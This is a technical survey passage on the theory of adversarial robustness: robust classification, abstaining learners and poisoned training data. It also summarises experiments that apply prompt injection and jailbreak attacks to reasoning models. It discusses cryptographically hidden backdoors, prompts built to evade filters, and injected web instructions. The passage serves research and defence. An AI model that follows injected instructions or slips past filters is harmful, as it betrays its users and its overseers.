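Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow this kind of robustness. They are hopeful because the number of possible alterations is exponential in these tasks too, so an efficient search might miss adversarial examples. However, Marro and Lombardi observed near-optimal attacks on small image networks, which suggests that an efficient search would find such examples.

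### The hardness that such a defence requires

Any defence of this kind depends on average-case hardness. Suppose that an efficient process generates the data, and that unlimited attackers beat a learner's classifiers with noticeably higher probability than any efficient attacker does. Garg and colleagues proved that one can then efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, although no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability.

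The proof turns the attack into a formula:

1. Train a classifier h and draw a new example (x, y).
2. Write a formula which states that some x′ within b flips of x has h(x′) ≠ y. Such a formula exists because an efficient algorithm can check both conditions.
3. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most α, since a solution is a successful attack.
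4. Draw many such formulas and ask for solutions to a fraction (α + β)/2 of them. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.45, this means a quarter. Almost every collection has enough solvable formulas, but efficient algorithms cannot reliably find enough solutions. Combining many collections makes their chance of success negligible.

This conclusion is stronger than P ≠ NP, but it may not be enough for cryptography. Building a one-way function would require generating hard formulas together with their solutions, and the procedure above doesn't produce the solutions. Garg and colleagues ask whether one-way functions also follow. Degwekar and colleagues obtained one-way functions in their win-win theorem, but they started from the assumption that a robust classifier is hard to learn.

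### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Comparing polynomial with unlimited computation is too coarse if both sides have large but finite budgets. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, measured each party's budget by the size of the circuit it can use, which is roughly its running time. They also let the attacker send any input at all, even one that is far from every natural input. In return, the attack must be hard to distinguish from natural data. They proved that every classification task has at least one of three schemes:

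| Scheme | What one party produces | Guarantee against opponents with a smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | An accurate classifier and secret test inputs | Anyone who copies the classifier gets the tests wrong and cannot distinguish them from natural inputs |
| Defence | An accurate classifier and a rule for flagging inputs | The classifier is mostly right on the attacker's inputs, or the rule flags them |
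| Transferable attack | Inputs chosen without seeing the defender's model | Every defender makes many errors on them and cannot distinguish them from natural inputs |

An owner can watermark a model by planting a backdoor in it, then use tests to recognise stolen copies. Someone who trains a model independently, with enough computation, can answer the tests correctly, so the tests don't implicate honest competitors. Cryptography can also help attackers hide. Theorists have constructed backdoors that no efficient test detects and harmful prompts that no efficient filter recognises, although *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack this protection.

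As a rule of thumb, the theorem suggests that a defender who can run about T² steps of computation can build a defence against attackers limited to T steps, if such a defence exists under the theorem's assumptions. For attackers limited to a million steps, the defender's budget would be about a trillion.

### Removing the watermark

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that the watermark is unnecessary. Suppose that circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn a classification task. Then at least one of the following exists:

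- a transferable attack of size about S that works against every defender of size below about √S
- a defence of size about S that works against every attacker of size below about √S.

Which of the two exists may vary with the input length n, so the theorem guarantees only that one of them exists for at least half of all lengths, in a limiting sense.

If there is no transferable attack, meaning one that fools every defender, then each attack fails against some defender, but possibly a different one each time. A defence has to withstand all attacks, so its existence does not follow immediately. Similarly, every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to some other move, yet no single move beats all the others. A player who chooses at random does equally well against every opponent, and the proof likewise lets both sides choose at random.

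Consider all attackers and defenders of size at most s = √S/log S. The attacker wants defenders to make errors on at least a fraction c of the inputs, while their flag rates on attacks and on natural inputs differ by less than g. For each attacker and defender, define the defender's payoff as

(probability of a correct label)/(1 − c) + (difference in flag rates)/g.

1. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, this game has a value v. By choosing at random with suitable probabilities, the attacker can keep the average payoff at or below v against every defender. The defender can likewise keep it at or above v against every attacker.
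2. The best random choice may involve an enormous number of circuits. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a uniform choice from a short list is nearly as good. There are about 2^(s log s) possible opponents, and a random list of about s log s circuits gives nearly the right average payoff against all of them at once.
3. One circuit that contains the whole list has size about s² log s, which is at most of order S. The quadratic gap between the two budgets comes from this step.
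4. If v is below 1, the attacker's list keeps both terms of the payoff below 1 against every small defender. Each defender then errs on more than a fraction c of the inputs, and its flag rates differ by less than g. The list is therefore a transferable attack.
5. If v is at least 1, the defender's list gives a randomised defender B that does well against every small attacker. The defence publishes an ordinary trained classifier f and tosses a coin in private. On heads, it flags an input if B flags it. On tails, it flags an input if B and f give it different labels.

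To see why step 5 works, suppose an attacker sees f and finds inputs on which f is often wrong. The game already includes attackers who first train a classifier themselves, so B also does well against this attacker. If B flags the attack at an unusual rate, so does the published rule. Otherwise B labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly, so it often disagrees with f. On natural inputs, B and f are both usually right and so usually agree, which means the flag rate is higher under attack.

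If the learner has an error of at most 1% and fails with probability at most 1%, the attack causes at least 10% errors and changes the flag rate by less than one percentage point. The defence guarantees that either f errs on at most 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the flag rates differ by at least 0.00005. Detecting such a small difference could take on the order of 1/0.00005², or 400 million, inputs. Converting the watermark into an attack also gives a choice between attack and defence from the earlier theorem, but the attack's flag rate could then differ from the natural one by 80 percentage points, which would be easy to detect.

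Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss regard both outcomes as good news, because a defender either has a defence or knows that no defence within the smaller budget would succeed. But the theorem doesn't show which outcome holds for a given task, such as image recognition. The proof also shows that the short lists exist but gives no efficient way to find them.

### A transferable attack from encryption

For some tasks, an attack fools every efficient defender even without a larger budget. In an example from Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, a natural input has the form

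(key, y, Enc(y)),

where the key is a public encryption key, y is a random bit and Enc(y) is its encryption. The label is the encrypted bit. Learning is trivial, because a classifier can read y from the middle of the input.

The attacker copies the public key from any natural input, encrypts a random bit y, and sends (key, y′, Enc(y)), where y′ is another random bit. The correct label is still y, and y′ contains no information about it. An efficient defender who could guess y noticeably more than half the time, or detect that y′ and y don't always match, would break the encryption. The attack therefore causes an error rate of about 50%, and no efficient defender can distinguish its inputs from natural data.

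The same idea can make any classification task vulnerable. The construction attaches an encrypted 0 to every natural input. In the new task, an input keeps its original label if its encrypted bit is 0 and gets the opposite label if the bit is 1. Natural inputs keep their labels, so learning is as easy as before. An attacker who replaces the encrypted 0 with an encrypted random bit makes the correct label unpredictable.

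These attacks rely on inputs that never occur naturally and whose correct labels only the holder of a secret key can determine. In practice, it may not matter how a classifier labels these inputs. The examples show that the theorem must allow for transferable attacks, but they are weak evidence that natural tasks have such attacks. For classes of small VC dimension, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computation if the classifier may abstain.

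### Tasks with many valid answers

The proof of the dichotomy fails for chatbots because a question usually has many acceptable answers. When B and f label an image differently, at least one of them is wrong, but two different summaries of a document may both be right, so a disagreement over a summary is no reason to raise a flag. The defender also cannot check directly whether an answer is acceptable, because the training data contain only examples of good answers.

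Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed a task of this kind that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when one budget is slightly less than the square of the other. The task is based on a long computation whose steps must run one after another, so using many processors at once doesn't help much. An input is the state of this computation after ℓ steps, where ℓ is called the input's level, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is any correct state at least √ℓ steps later, also with a proof.

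Half of all natural inputs are encrypted, which hides their level, and the rest are unencrypted. Level ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ), so most inputs have low levels. A learner with budget S can therefore run the computation for a while, store one state at a fairly high level, and use it to answer almost every natural input.

However, no model the learner publishes can produce valid states much beyond level S. An attacker can therefore make the model fail by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it. Each valid answer raises the level by at least √ℓ, so after about 2√S rounds the level exceeds S and the model must have failed in some round. If S is a trillion, this takes about two million rounds. The attacker encrypts the input on which the model fails, because an unencrypted input at such a level would be conspicuous. Mixing it in equal proportion with natural unencrypted inputs makes the attack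 look like natural data.

A learner might try to publish a model that does better on encrypted inputs than on unencrypted inputs. The encryption scheme therefore lets the attacker create some encrypted inputs whose secret key it holds. The attacker can then decrypt the model's answers to these inputs and check whether they are valid.

### Computing after the input arrives

The same task has a successful defence if the defender may compute after seeing the input. The defender takes the state in the input and continues the computation for about √S steps. This is always enough, because an attacker whose computation is limited to order S cannot produce states beyond a level of order S. With S equal to a trillion, the defender runs about a million steps per input, ignoring factors that depend on the input length. If the input is encrypted, the defender uses fully homomorphic encryption to continue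 the computation without decrypting it.

This defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance, so no transferable attack of size about S exists. Yet every published model fails against an attack designed for it. So for this task, even though each model can be attacked, it doesn't follow that a single attack works on all of them.

The theorem compares the active defender with fixed, published models that use far fewer than √S steps per input. This limit is necessary because a model that could run the extra steps itself would be as good as the active defender. Such a separation is impossible in classification, because the defender could use the extra computation in the flagging rule to flag every disagreement with the published model.

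In a second task, the limited resource is data instead of computation steps. Its inputs contain proofs that someone knows a certain number of digital signatures, and these signatures can be obtained only from examples. A defender trained on about K examples can withstand every attack by collecting about √K new examples after the input arrives, but no fixed model trained on about K examples is safe.

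Nobody knows whether every learnable task with many valid answers has a transferable attack or a defence when one party's budget is the square of the other's. It is also unknown whether some classification task has neither when the larger budget is less than the square of the smaller.

### Experiments with reasoning models

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss present their result as formal evidence for an effect already seen in experiments. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can vary how long they do so. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning, without training them on the attacks.

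In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, for example. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page. Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview violate its content policies. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed.

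Longer reasoning did not always help. Where a policy was ambiguous, attackers kept finding harmless-looking versions of harmful requests, and it was often unclear whether the answers broke any rule. Some prompts made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable. On photographs altered to fool Google's Bard, longer reasoning reduced the attack success rate against a version of o1 with vision only from 46% to 39%.

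*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in open-source models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) made the model QwQ-32B ignore about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

The effect reversed when they counted what the models wrote in their reasoning, which some providers show to users. The share of cases where one model's reasoning was free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20%. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something harmful. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, the total risk would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. Leaking a password in visible reasoning is a failure in itself, but an injected instruction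 that appears there may do no harm if it doesn't affect the final answer.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made a model somewhat robust to similar attacks. They compared three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. They increased computation by repeating a sentence in the prompt, one that contradicted the attacker's goal, and counted the gradient steps an attacker with full access to the model needed to succeed. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

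| Adversarial training | Steps with no repetition | Steps with five repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

With a quarter of that pixel limit, the lightly trained model also benefited, going from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. In a separate test on the Bard photographs, the models were told to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training and from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one. Only the second increase passed the chosen significance test, but the two gains differ by only six images out of 200. The gradient attacks are therefore better evidence for the hypothesis.

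These findings fit the theorem only loosely. In the theorem, the defender's computation after the input arrives does not use the published model, whereas in the experiments of McDonald and colleagues the benefit of this computation depends on how the model was trained. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss acknowledge this difference and leave open whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse the trained model. They also cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of image defences that do extra computation on each input. None of these defences did better than a fixed model against attacks adapted to them, and all took longer to run.

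### The cryptographic assumptions

The choice between an attack and a defence in classification requires no unproven assumption. The other results do:

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that check signatures | One-way functions that take exponential time to invert, which give short signatures |
| Transferable attack on encrypted bits | Public-key encryption |
| Active defence that uses extra running time | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, computations that parallel processing cannot speed up much, and short proofs that one can update after each step |
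| Active defence that uses extra examples | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, digital signatures, and short proofs of knowledge that reveal nothing else |

In identity-based encryption, any string, such as a name, can serve as a public key. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss say they did not try to minimise these assumptions. However, their transferable attack requires only ordinary public-key encryption, whereas the earlier paper used fully homomorphic encryption.

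Their example of a suitable public-key scheme is Regev's, whose security depends on lattice problems being hard. If someone found an efficient algorithm for these problems, the transferable attack could use any other secure public-key scheme, but the active defences would be harder to repair because practically all known fully homomorphic encryption relies on lattices. The signature-based classifiers need only one-way functions, which do not have to come from lattices.

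The theorems of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss limit all parties to ordinary Boolean circuits, so an algorithm that needs a quantum computer would not contradict them, but it would make them less relevant to an attacker who has one.

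## Arbitrary test inputs and classifiers that may abstain

Real attackers need not keep their changes small. Spammers can get explicit images past filters, for example, by laying a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) therefore let the adversary submit any input. They assume only that the correct labels come from a fixed function f in a class H of VC dimension d.

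A classifier that must label every input cannot have a low error rate in this setting, because the adversary can find one input that it mislabels and submit it repeatedly. Some inputs may also be so unlike the training data that the data do not determine their labels. The classifier must therefore be able to abstain, but its abstentions must also be limited, because a classifier that always abstains makes no errors.

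Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify, and rejects all others. In PQ learning, both of these rates must be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Error rate: the probability that an input from Q is in S and h mislabels it.
- Rejection rate: the probability that an input from P is not in S.

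The rejection rate is measured on ordinary inputs because an adversary who submits only unpredictable inputs can make the classifier reject nearly all of them. If an adversary instead replaces 10% of the ordinary inputs, a classifier with a 1% rejection rate rejects at most 11% of the mixture.

### Rejecting disagreements

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, uses m labelled training inputs and m unlabelled test inputs. The adversary may choose the test inputs after seeing the training data and the trained classifier. The algorithm works as follows:

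1. Find a classifier h in H that fits the training data.
2. Find a classifier c in H that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test set, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

For example, let H consist of classifiers that output 1 on an interval of the line and 0 elsewhere, so d = 2. Suppose the training inputs 40 and 60 have label 1, the training inputs 10 and 90 have label 0, and h is the interval from 40 to 60. The test inputs are 5, 20, 45, 50, 55, 70, 72, 74, 76 and 95, and ε = 0.1. The interval from 15 to 85 also fits the training data, but it disagrees with h at 20, 70, 72, 74 and 76. Rejectron therefore rejects everything from 15 to 40 and from 60 to 85, except 40 and 60. Every interval that fits the training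 data agrees with h on the other five test inputs, so the algorithm stops, and h is right on all five.

The unlabelled test inputs matter most when every training label is 0. Suppose the training inputs are 10, 20, …, 100 and h always outputs 0. The true interval could lie in any gap between them. If 12 of 20 test inputs lie between 30 and 40, and the other eight lie in eight different gaps, Rejectron rejects the 12 and accepts the eight. The true interval can contain at most one of the eight, so h makes at most one error on them. A learner that had not seen the test inputs would have to reject any input in any gap, because the adversary could put all its inputs into the gap that contains the true interval.

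### The guarantee

Step 2 takes a single call to an empirical risk minimizer (ERM), which finds a classifier in H with the fewest errors on a given data set. The data set contains m + 1 copies of each training input, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite label to h's. Disagreeing with h on one training input therefore adds more errors than getting every test input wrong. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

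When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h misclassifies make up at most a fraction ε of the test set. The true function f agrees with h on all training inputs, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h misclassified more accepted inputs than that, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm would continue.

To bound the rejections, compare the m training inputs with m fresh ordinary inputs. Rejectron never rejects a training input. If we divide the 2m inputs at random into training and fresh ones, a rejected region that contains r of them misses all the training inputs with probability at most 2^(−r). The region depends on at most 1/ε + 1 classifiers from H, so by Sauer's lemma it can pick out only about (2m)^(d/ε + d) different subsets of the 2m inputs. It is therefore unlikely that any possible region misses the training inputs but contains many fresh ones.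 With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the test set and the rejection rate on the fresh inputs are both at most

ε = √(2d log₂(2m)/m) + log₂(1/δ)/m.

For intervals and δ = 0.05, this bound is 7.6% with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, and 0.9% with a million of each. The bound for future inputs from Q has the same form with larger constants.

Up to logarithms, Rejectron needs d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε in ordinary learning without label noise. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for some classes. To see why, suppose each of 100 rare inputs has probability 1/10,000 under P and 1/100 under Q. One of them has the label 1, and all other inputs have the label 0. A sample of 10,000 training examples misses about 37 of the rare inputs. If the one with label 1 is among them, the learner can reject all 37, which make up 0.37% of ordinary inputs, or answer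 0 on all of them and get 1% of the test inputs wrong. In ordinary learning, always answering 0 would give an error of 0.01%.

Label noise is more damaging. If the best classifier in H has error η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

Unlike the flagging rules of Gluch and colleagues, Rejectron withstands attackers with unlimited computation, but it needs the test inputs in a batch. An image filter that must classify each image immediately could still run Rejectron every evening to find images for review.

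Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters, using two test sets. Half of the first set consisted of near-copies of a few letters that the trained classifier had misread, and half of the second consisted of unfamiliar capitals. SelectiveNet, a leading abstaining network that does not use test inputs, was wrong on 77% of the inputs it accepted from the first set. Its error on the second set was 0.8%. A much simplified relative of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, had low error and rejection rates on both sets.

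### The computational cost

The data set in step 2 may have labels that no classifier in H fits, and minimising errors on such data is NP-hard even for halfspaces. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces ERM with a reliable learner, which only has to cope with errors in one direction. A false alarm is an output of 1 on an example labelled 0. A reliable learner produces a classifier that makes almost no false alarms and misses at most slightly more of the examples labelled 1 than the best classifier in H that makes none.

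Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier c. It then handles the inputs with c(x) = 0 as follows:

1. Build a data set of ordinary inputs with their training labels, which are nearly all 0, and an equal number of test inputs, all labelled 1.
2. Run the reliable learner on this data set and reject the inputs to which its classifier gives the label 1.
3. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until a round rejects hardly any of them.

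The true function f makes no false alarms on this data set, and c is wrong on the remaining test inputs where f is 1. As long as these are a noticeable share of what remains, the reliable learner must therefore find a classifier that rejects about as many inputs. This classifier makes few false alarms, so it rejects few ordinary inputs. For ε = 0.1, the procedure needs at most 46 rounds. It handles the inputs with c(x) = 1 in the same way, with the labels reversed.

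The split is necessary. Suppose H contains the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the training inputs are u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. The learner must reject v and −v because the training labels do not determine their labels. Every halfspace in H contains one input from each pair, so none separates u and −u from v and −v. After the split, the group with c(x) = 0 contains only one input from each pair, and a halfspace can separate those two.

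Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse by building a reliable learner from a PQ learner. The reliable learner runs the PQ learner with the examples labelled 0 as training data and those labelled 1 as test inputs, then outputs 1 wherever the PQ learner outputs 1 or abstains. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

This places PQ learning between ordinary and agnostic learning. Parities are PQ-learnable in polynomial time, because the training labels determine the label of any test input that is a sum, modulo 2, of training inputs, and the learner can reject the rest. Agnostic learning of parities is believed to be intractable. Conjunctions are easy in ordinary learning, but PQ learning them is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which join conjunctions by "or". If a DNF has s conjunctions, each is 0 wherever the formula is 0, and at least one is 1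 on at least 1/s of the inputs where the formula is 1. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find a classifier about as good as that conjunction, and boosting would combine such classifiers into an accurate one. The question of whether DNFs are efficiently learnable for all distributions dates from Valiant's 1984 paper and was still open in May 2026.

### Rejecting a whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines TDS learning, in which the learner either rejects the entire test set, rather than individual inputs, or outputs a classifier with error at most ε on test inputs. If P and Q are the same, the learner must accept with high probability.

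The general method assumes that P is a known distribution such as a Gaussian. It compares moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, and rejects the test inputs if any of their moments differs noticeably from that of P. Otherwise, it fits a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and outputs its sign. This works if two low-degree polynomials p and q satisfy p ≤ f ≤ q everywhere and the average of (q − p)² is small under P. That average depends only on moments, so it is also small on any test set that passes.

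For convex sets under a Gaussian distribution and monotone functions under uniform random bits, every TDS learning algorithm takes time exponential in the number of coordinates n, while ordinary learning to a fixed accuracy takes time exponential only in about √n.

A few distant inputs can change a moment greatly, so the test may reject a data set because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) removes such inputs instead. If the average of p² is much larger on the test inputs than under P for some low-degree polynomial p, the algorithm rejects the inputs where p² exceeds a threshold. Nearly all of these are outliers. This method gave the first efficient PQ learners for halfspaces under Gaussian inputs.

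*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only the average of q − p to be small, not the average of its square, which makes more classes tractable. Its filter ensures that averages of nonnegative polynomials over the accepted test inputs are at most a constant factor larger than under P. The moments don't have to match. For example, if P is uniform between −1 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1, the learner must accept almost all of Q, even though Q's moments differ from those of P.

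Without assumptions on P, the coarser choice doesn't make learning easier. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, turned any efficient TDS learner that works for all distributions into an efficient PQ learner. Suppose the TDS learner rejects the test set. Start with k ordinary inputs, where k is the number of test inputs it uses, and replace them with test inputs one at a time. The probability of acceptance falls by a constant in total, so some single replacement lowers it by at least a constant divided by k. The learner can therefore distinguish one test input from one ordinary input slightly better than by guessing. A form of boosting combines many such weak tests and sorts inputs into regions of three kinds:

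- The TDS learner accepts the test inputs in the region and supplies a classifier for it.
- The region contains almost only test inputs, so the PQ learner rejects it.
- The region contains almost only ordinary inputs, so any label is safe.

TDS learning of halfspaces for all distributions is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. No polynomial-time algorithm was known even for learning intersections of two halfspaces.

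The same paper shows that label queries remove this obstacle. Before seeing the test inputs, the learner asks for the labels of random Gaussian points and uses them to estimate the weight vector w. For inputs of length 1, an estimate within γ/3 of w gives scores that are off by at most γ/3, so the learner can safely classify any input whose estimated score is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value. The learner then applies a linear transformation that moves some of the remaining training inputs away from the boundary, and repeats the procedure until few are left.

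These are the PQ learning times for fixed error and rejection rates:

| Class | Ordinary inputs | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | Any distribution | Polynomial | Kalai and Kanade |
| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | Gaussian and other log-concave distributions | Polynomial | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| Polynomial threshold functions of fixed degree | Gaussian | Polynomial | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
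| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | n^(O(log s)) | Goel and colleagues |
| DNFs of size s | Uniform bits | n^(O(log² s)) | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| Halfspaces, with label queries | Any distribution | Polynomial | Klivans and colleagues (2026) |

### Inputs injected into a stream

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) models this as T rounds. In each round, the input is either drawn from P or chosen by an adversary. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Errors count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only on inputs drawn from P.

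Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 above an unknown threshold. The labels seen so far narrow the threshold to an interval. While this interval is longer than 1/T, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the longer part of it, so every error at least halves the interval. After that, the learner abstains on inputs inside the interval. With T equal to a million rounds, it makes at most 20 errors and on average abstains on at most one ordinary input. An adversary who keeps choosing the middle of the interval can force a learner that may not abstain to err in half of all rounds, on average.

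For other classes of finite VC dimension, the learner replaces the interval's length with the probability that the remaining classifiers shatter k random ordinary inputs. The learner must know P to compute this probability. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrected parts of the original argument for unknown P and extended the known-P case to thresholds with random label noise.

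*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) handles unknown P for every class of finite VC dimension, if the adversary cannot adapt its injections to the learner's answers. Its learners can trade errors for abstentions, and a matching lower bound shows that the tradeoff is optimal in the worst case. They do almost as well if they never see the labels of the inputs they abstain on. When injections are adaptive and P is unknown, the paper improves earlier bounds only for classes that satisfy a further condition. Montasser also cites 2026 extensions of the sequential model by Edelman and Goel and by Yu and Blanchard.

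### Detectors for small perturbations

Many defences against small perturbations try to detect altered inputs, which seems easier than classifying them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they studied. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that works at radius ρ yields a robust classifier for radius ρ/2.

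Suppose a system accepts an input x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ρ of x. We can then classify an altered input z within ρ/2 of x by searching all inputs within ρ/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and outputting its label. The search always succeeds, because x is such an input. Any input it finds is within ρ/2 + ρ/2 = ρ of x, so the label is correct.

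The new classifier needs no additional training data, but it is far too slow to use. If the adversary may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 4 brightness levels, its search covers up to 9^3072 images.

For the usual norms, a similar argument works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at radius ρ/2 gives a detector that accepts an input only if the classifier's label is constant within ρ/2 of it. If the detector accepts an altered input z within ρ of x, the midpoint between them is within ρ/2 of both, so z has the same label as x. With unlimited computation, detection is no easier than classification at half the radius.

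Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates imply an inefficient classifier far more robust than any known one. Such a claim could still be true if robust classification is limited by computation rather than data. But it would mean that the detector's training data already suffice for a breakthrough in robustness, which its designers probably did not intend to claim. More likely, they tested the detector against attacks that were too weak.

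The reduction applies only to detectors that withstand every alteration within ρ. It doesn't apply to the signature checks of Garg and colleagues, which need to stop only efficient attackers and would fail against an exhaustive search for forged signatures. It also doesn't apply to Rejectron, which decides what to reject only after seeing the whole test set.

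## Learning from training data that an adversary has corrupted

An adversary may tamper with the training data instead of the test inputs, for example by uploading mislabelled pictures to a website where a developer collects images. The trained classifier then receives only unaltered inputs, so its ordinary error rate measures the damage.

### Malicious and nasty noise

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed it in 1993. Let c be the target function in the class H, and let η be the noise rate. The learner receives each example as follows:

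1. Nature draws an input x from the data distribution and labels it c(x).
2. A coin comes up heads with probability η.
3. On tails, the learner receives (x, c(x)). On heads, the adversary gives the learner any input with any label.

The adversary knows the target and the examples so far, but chance decides which examples it may replace. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removed this restriction in 2002 with nasty noise:

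1. Nature draws the whole sample of m examples, with correct labels.
2. The adversary inspects the sample and chooses about ηm examples.
3. It replaces them with anything it likes and passes the sample to the learner.

A nasty adversary can therefore remove the most informative examples. This makes little difference to a learner with unlimited computation, because for any class of finite VC dimension, an ERM trained on a large enough corrupted sample has error of order η under either kind of noise.

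### The error that noise makes unavoidable

Suppose two functions in H agree on an input a and disagree on an input b. Let b have probability ε and a have probability 1 − ε. Whenever the malicious adversary controls an example, it presents b with the wrong label. The learner then sees b with the correct label with probability (1 − η)ε and b with the wrong label with probability η. If η = ε/(1 + ε), these probabilities are equal, so the data look the same whichever function is the target. Any fixed label for b is wrong for one of the two targets and causes an error of ε, however large the sample.

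Solving for ε gives Kearns and Li's limit of η/(1 − η), or 11.1% for a noise rate of 10%. At the same noise rate, a nasty adversary can force an error of 2η, or 20%. It does this when b has probability 2η by reversing the label on half of the copies of b. Each reversal removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, whereas a malicious adversary can only add wrong labels.

### Learners that must work for every distribution

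Nasty noise is at least as hard as malicious noise at the same rate η. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that it is no harder for efficient algorithms if the learner must work for every data distribution. An efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient learner with error about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. If ε is Kearns and Li's limit, the new error is 2η, which is the best possible for classifiers that give each input a fixed label.

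The proof starts with an adversary who must choose its corruptions before the sample is drawn. This adversary removes a share η of the data distribution D and adds an equal share of arbitrary examples. Rescaling what remains of D gives another distribution D′. The learner therefore faces malicious noise on D′, and since it works for every distribution, its error on D′ is at most ε. The removed share can add at most η to its error on D.

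A nasty adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. Blanc and Valiant had shown that drawing a larger sample and training on a random part of it removes most of this advantage. Their method needs many more examples if the learner must succeed with very high probability, so Blanc and colleagues also needed a way to raise a learner's probability of success. The usual way is to train classifiers on separate parts of the data and test them all on a held-out part. This can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary can coordinate its corruptions across the parts. Blanc and colleagues found a procedure that makes the classifiers' errors behave almost as if the parts were independent.

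### Learners for one known distribution

The first step of that proof fails if the learner works only for a particular D, because D′ is a different distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that the gap can then be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist. For every r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately from uniformly random inputs under malicious noise of some constant rate η, but no efficient algorithm can learn it to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise of rate η/r.

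Each function in the class contains a secret codeword. Some inputs reveal its bits, with many inputs for each bit. On all other inputs, the labels are values of a pseudorandom function whose key comes from the codeword and a short seed.

- A malicious adversary can add false examples of a bit, but it cannot choose to remove the true ones. The learner sees conflicting labels and treats the bit as missing. The code allows it to list a few possible codewords despite many missing bits. It then tries each codeword with each seed and keeps the one that predicts the other labels.
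- The codewords contain very few 1s. A nasty adversary replaces every example that reveals a 1 with one that shows a 0, so the learner sees only zeros, whatever the codeword is. Without the key, the other labels look like coin tosses.

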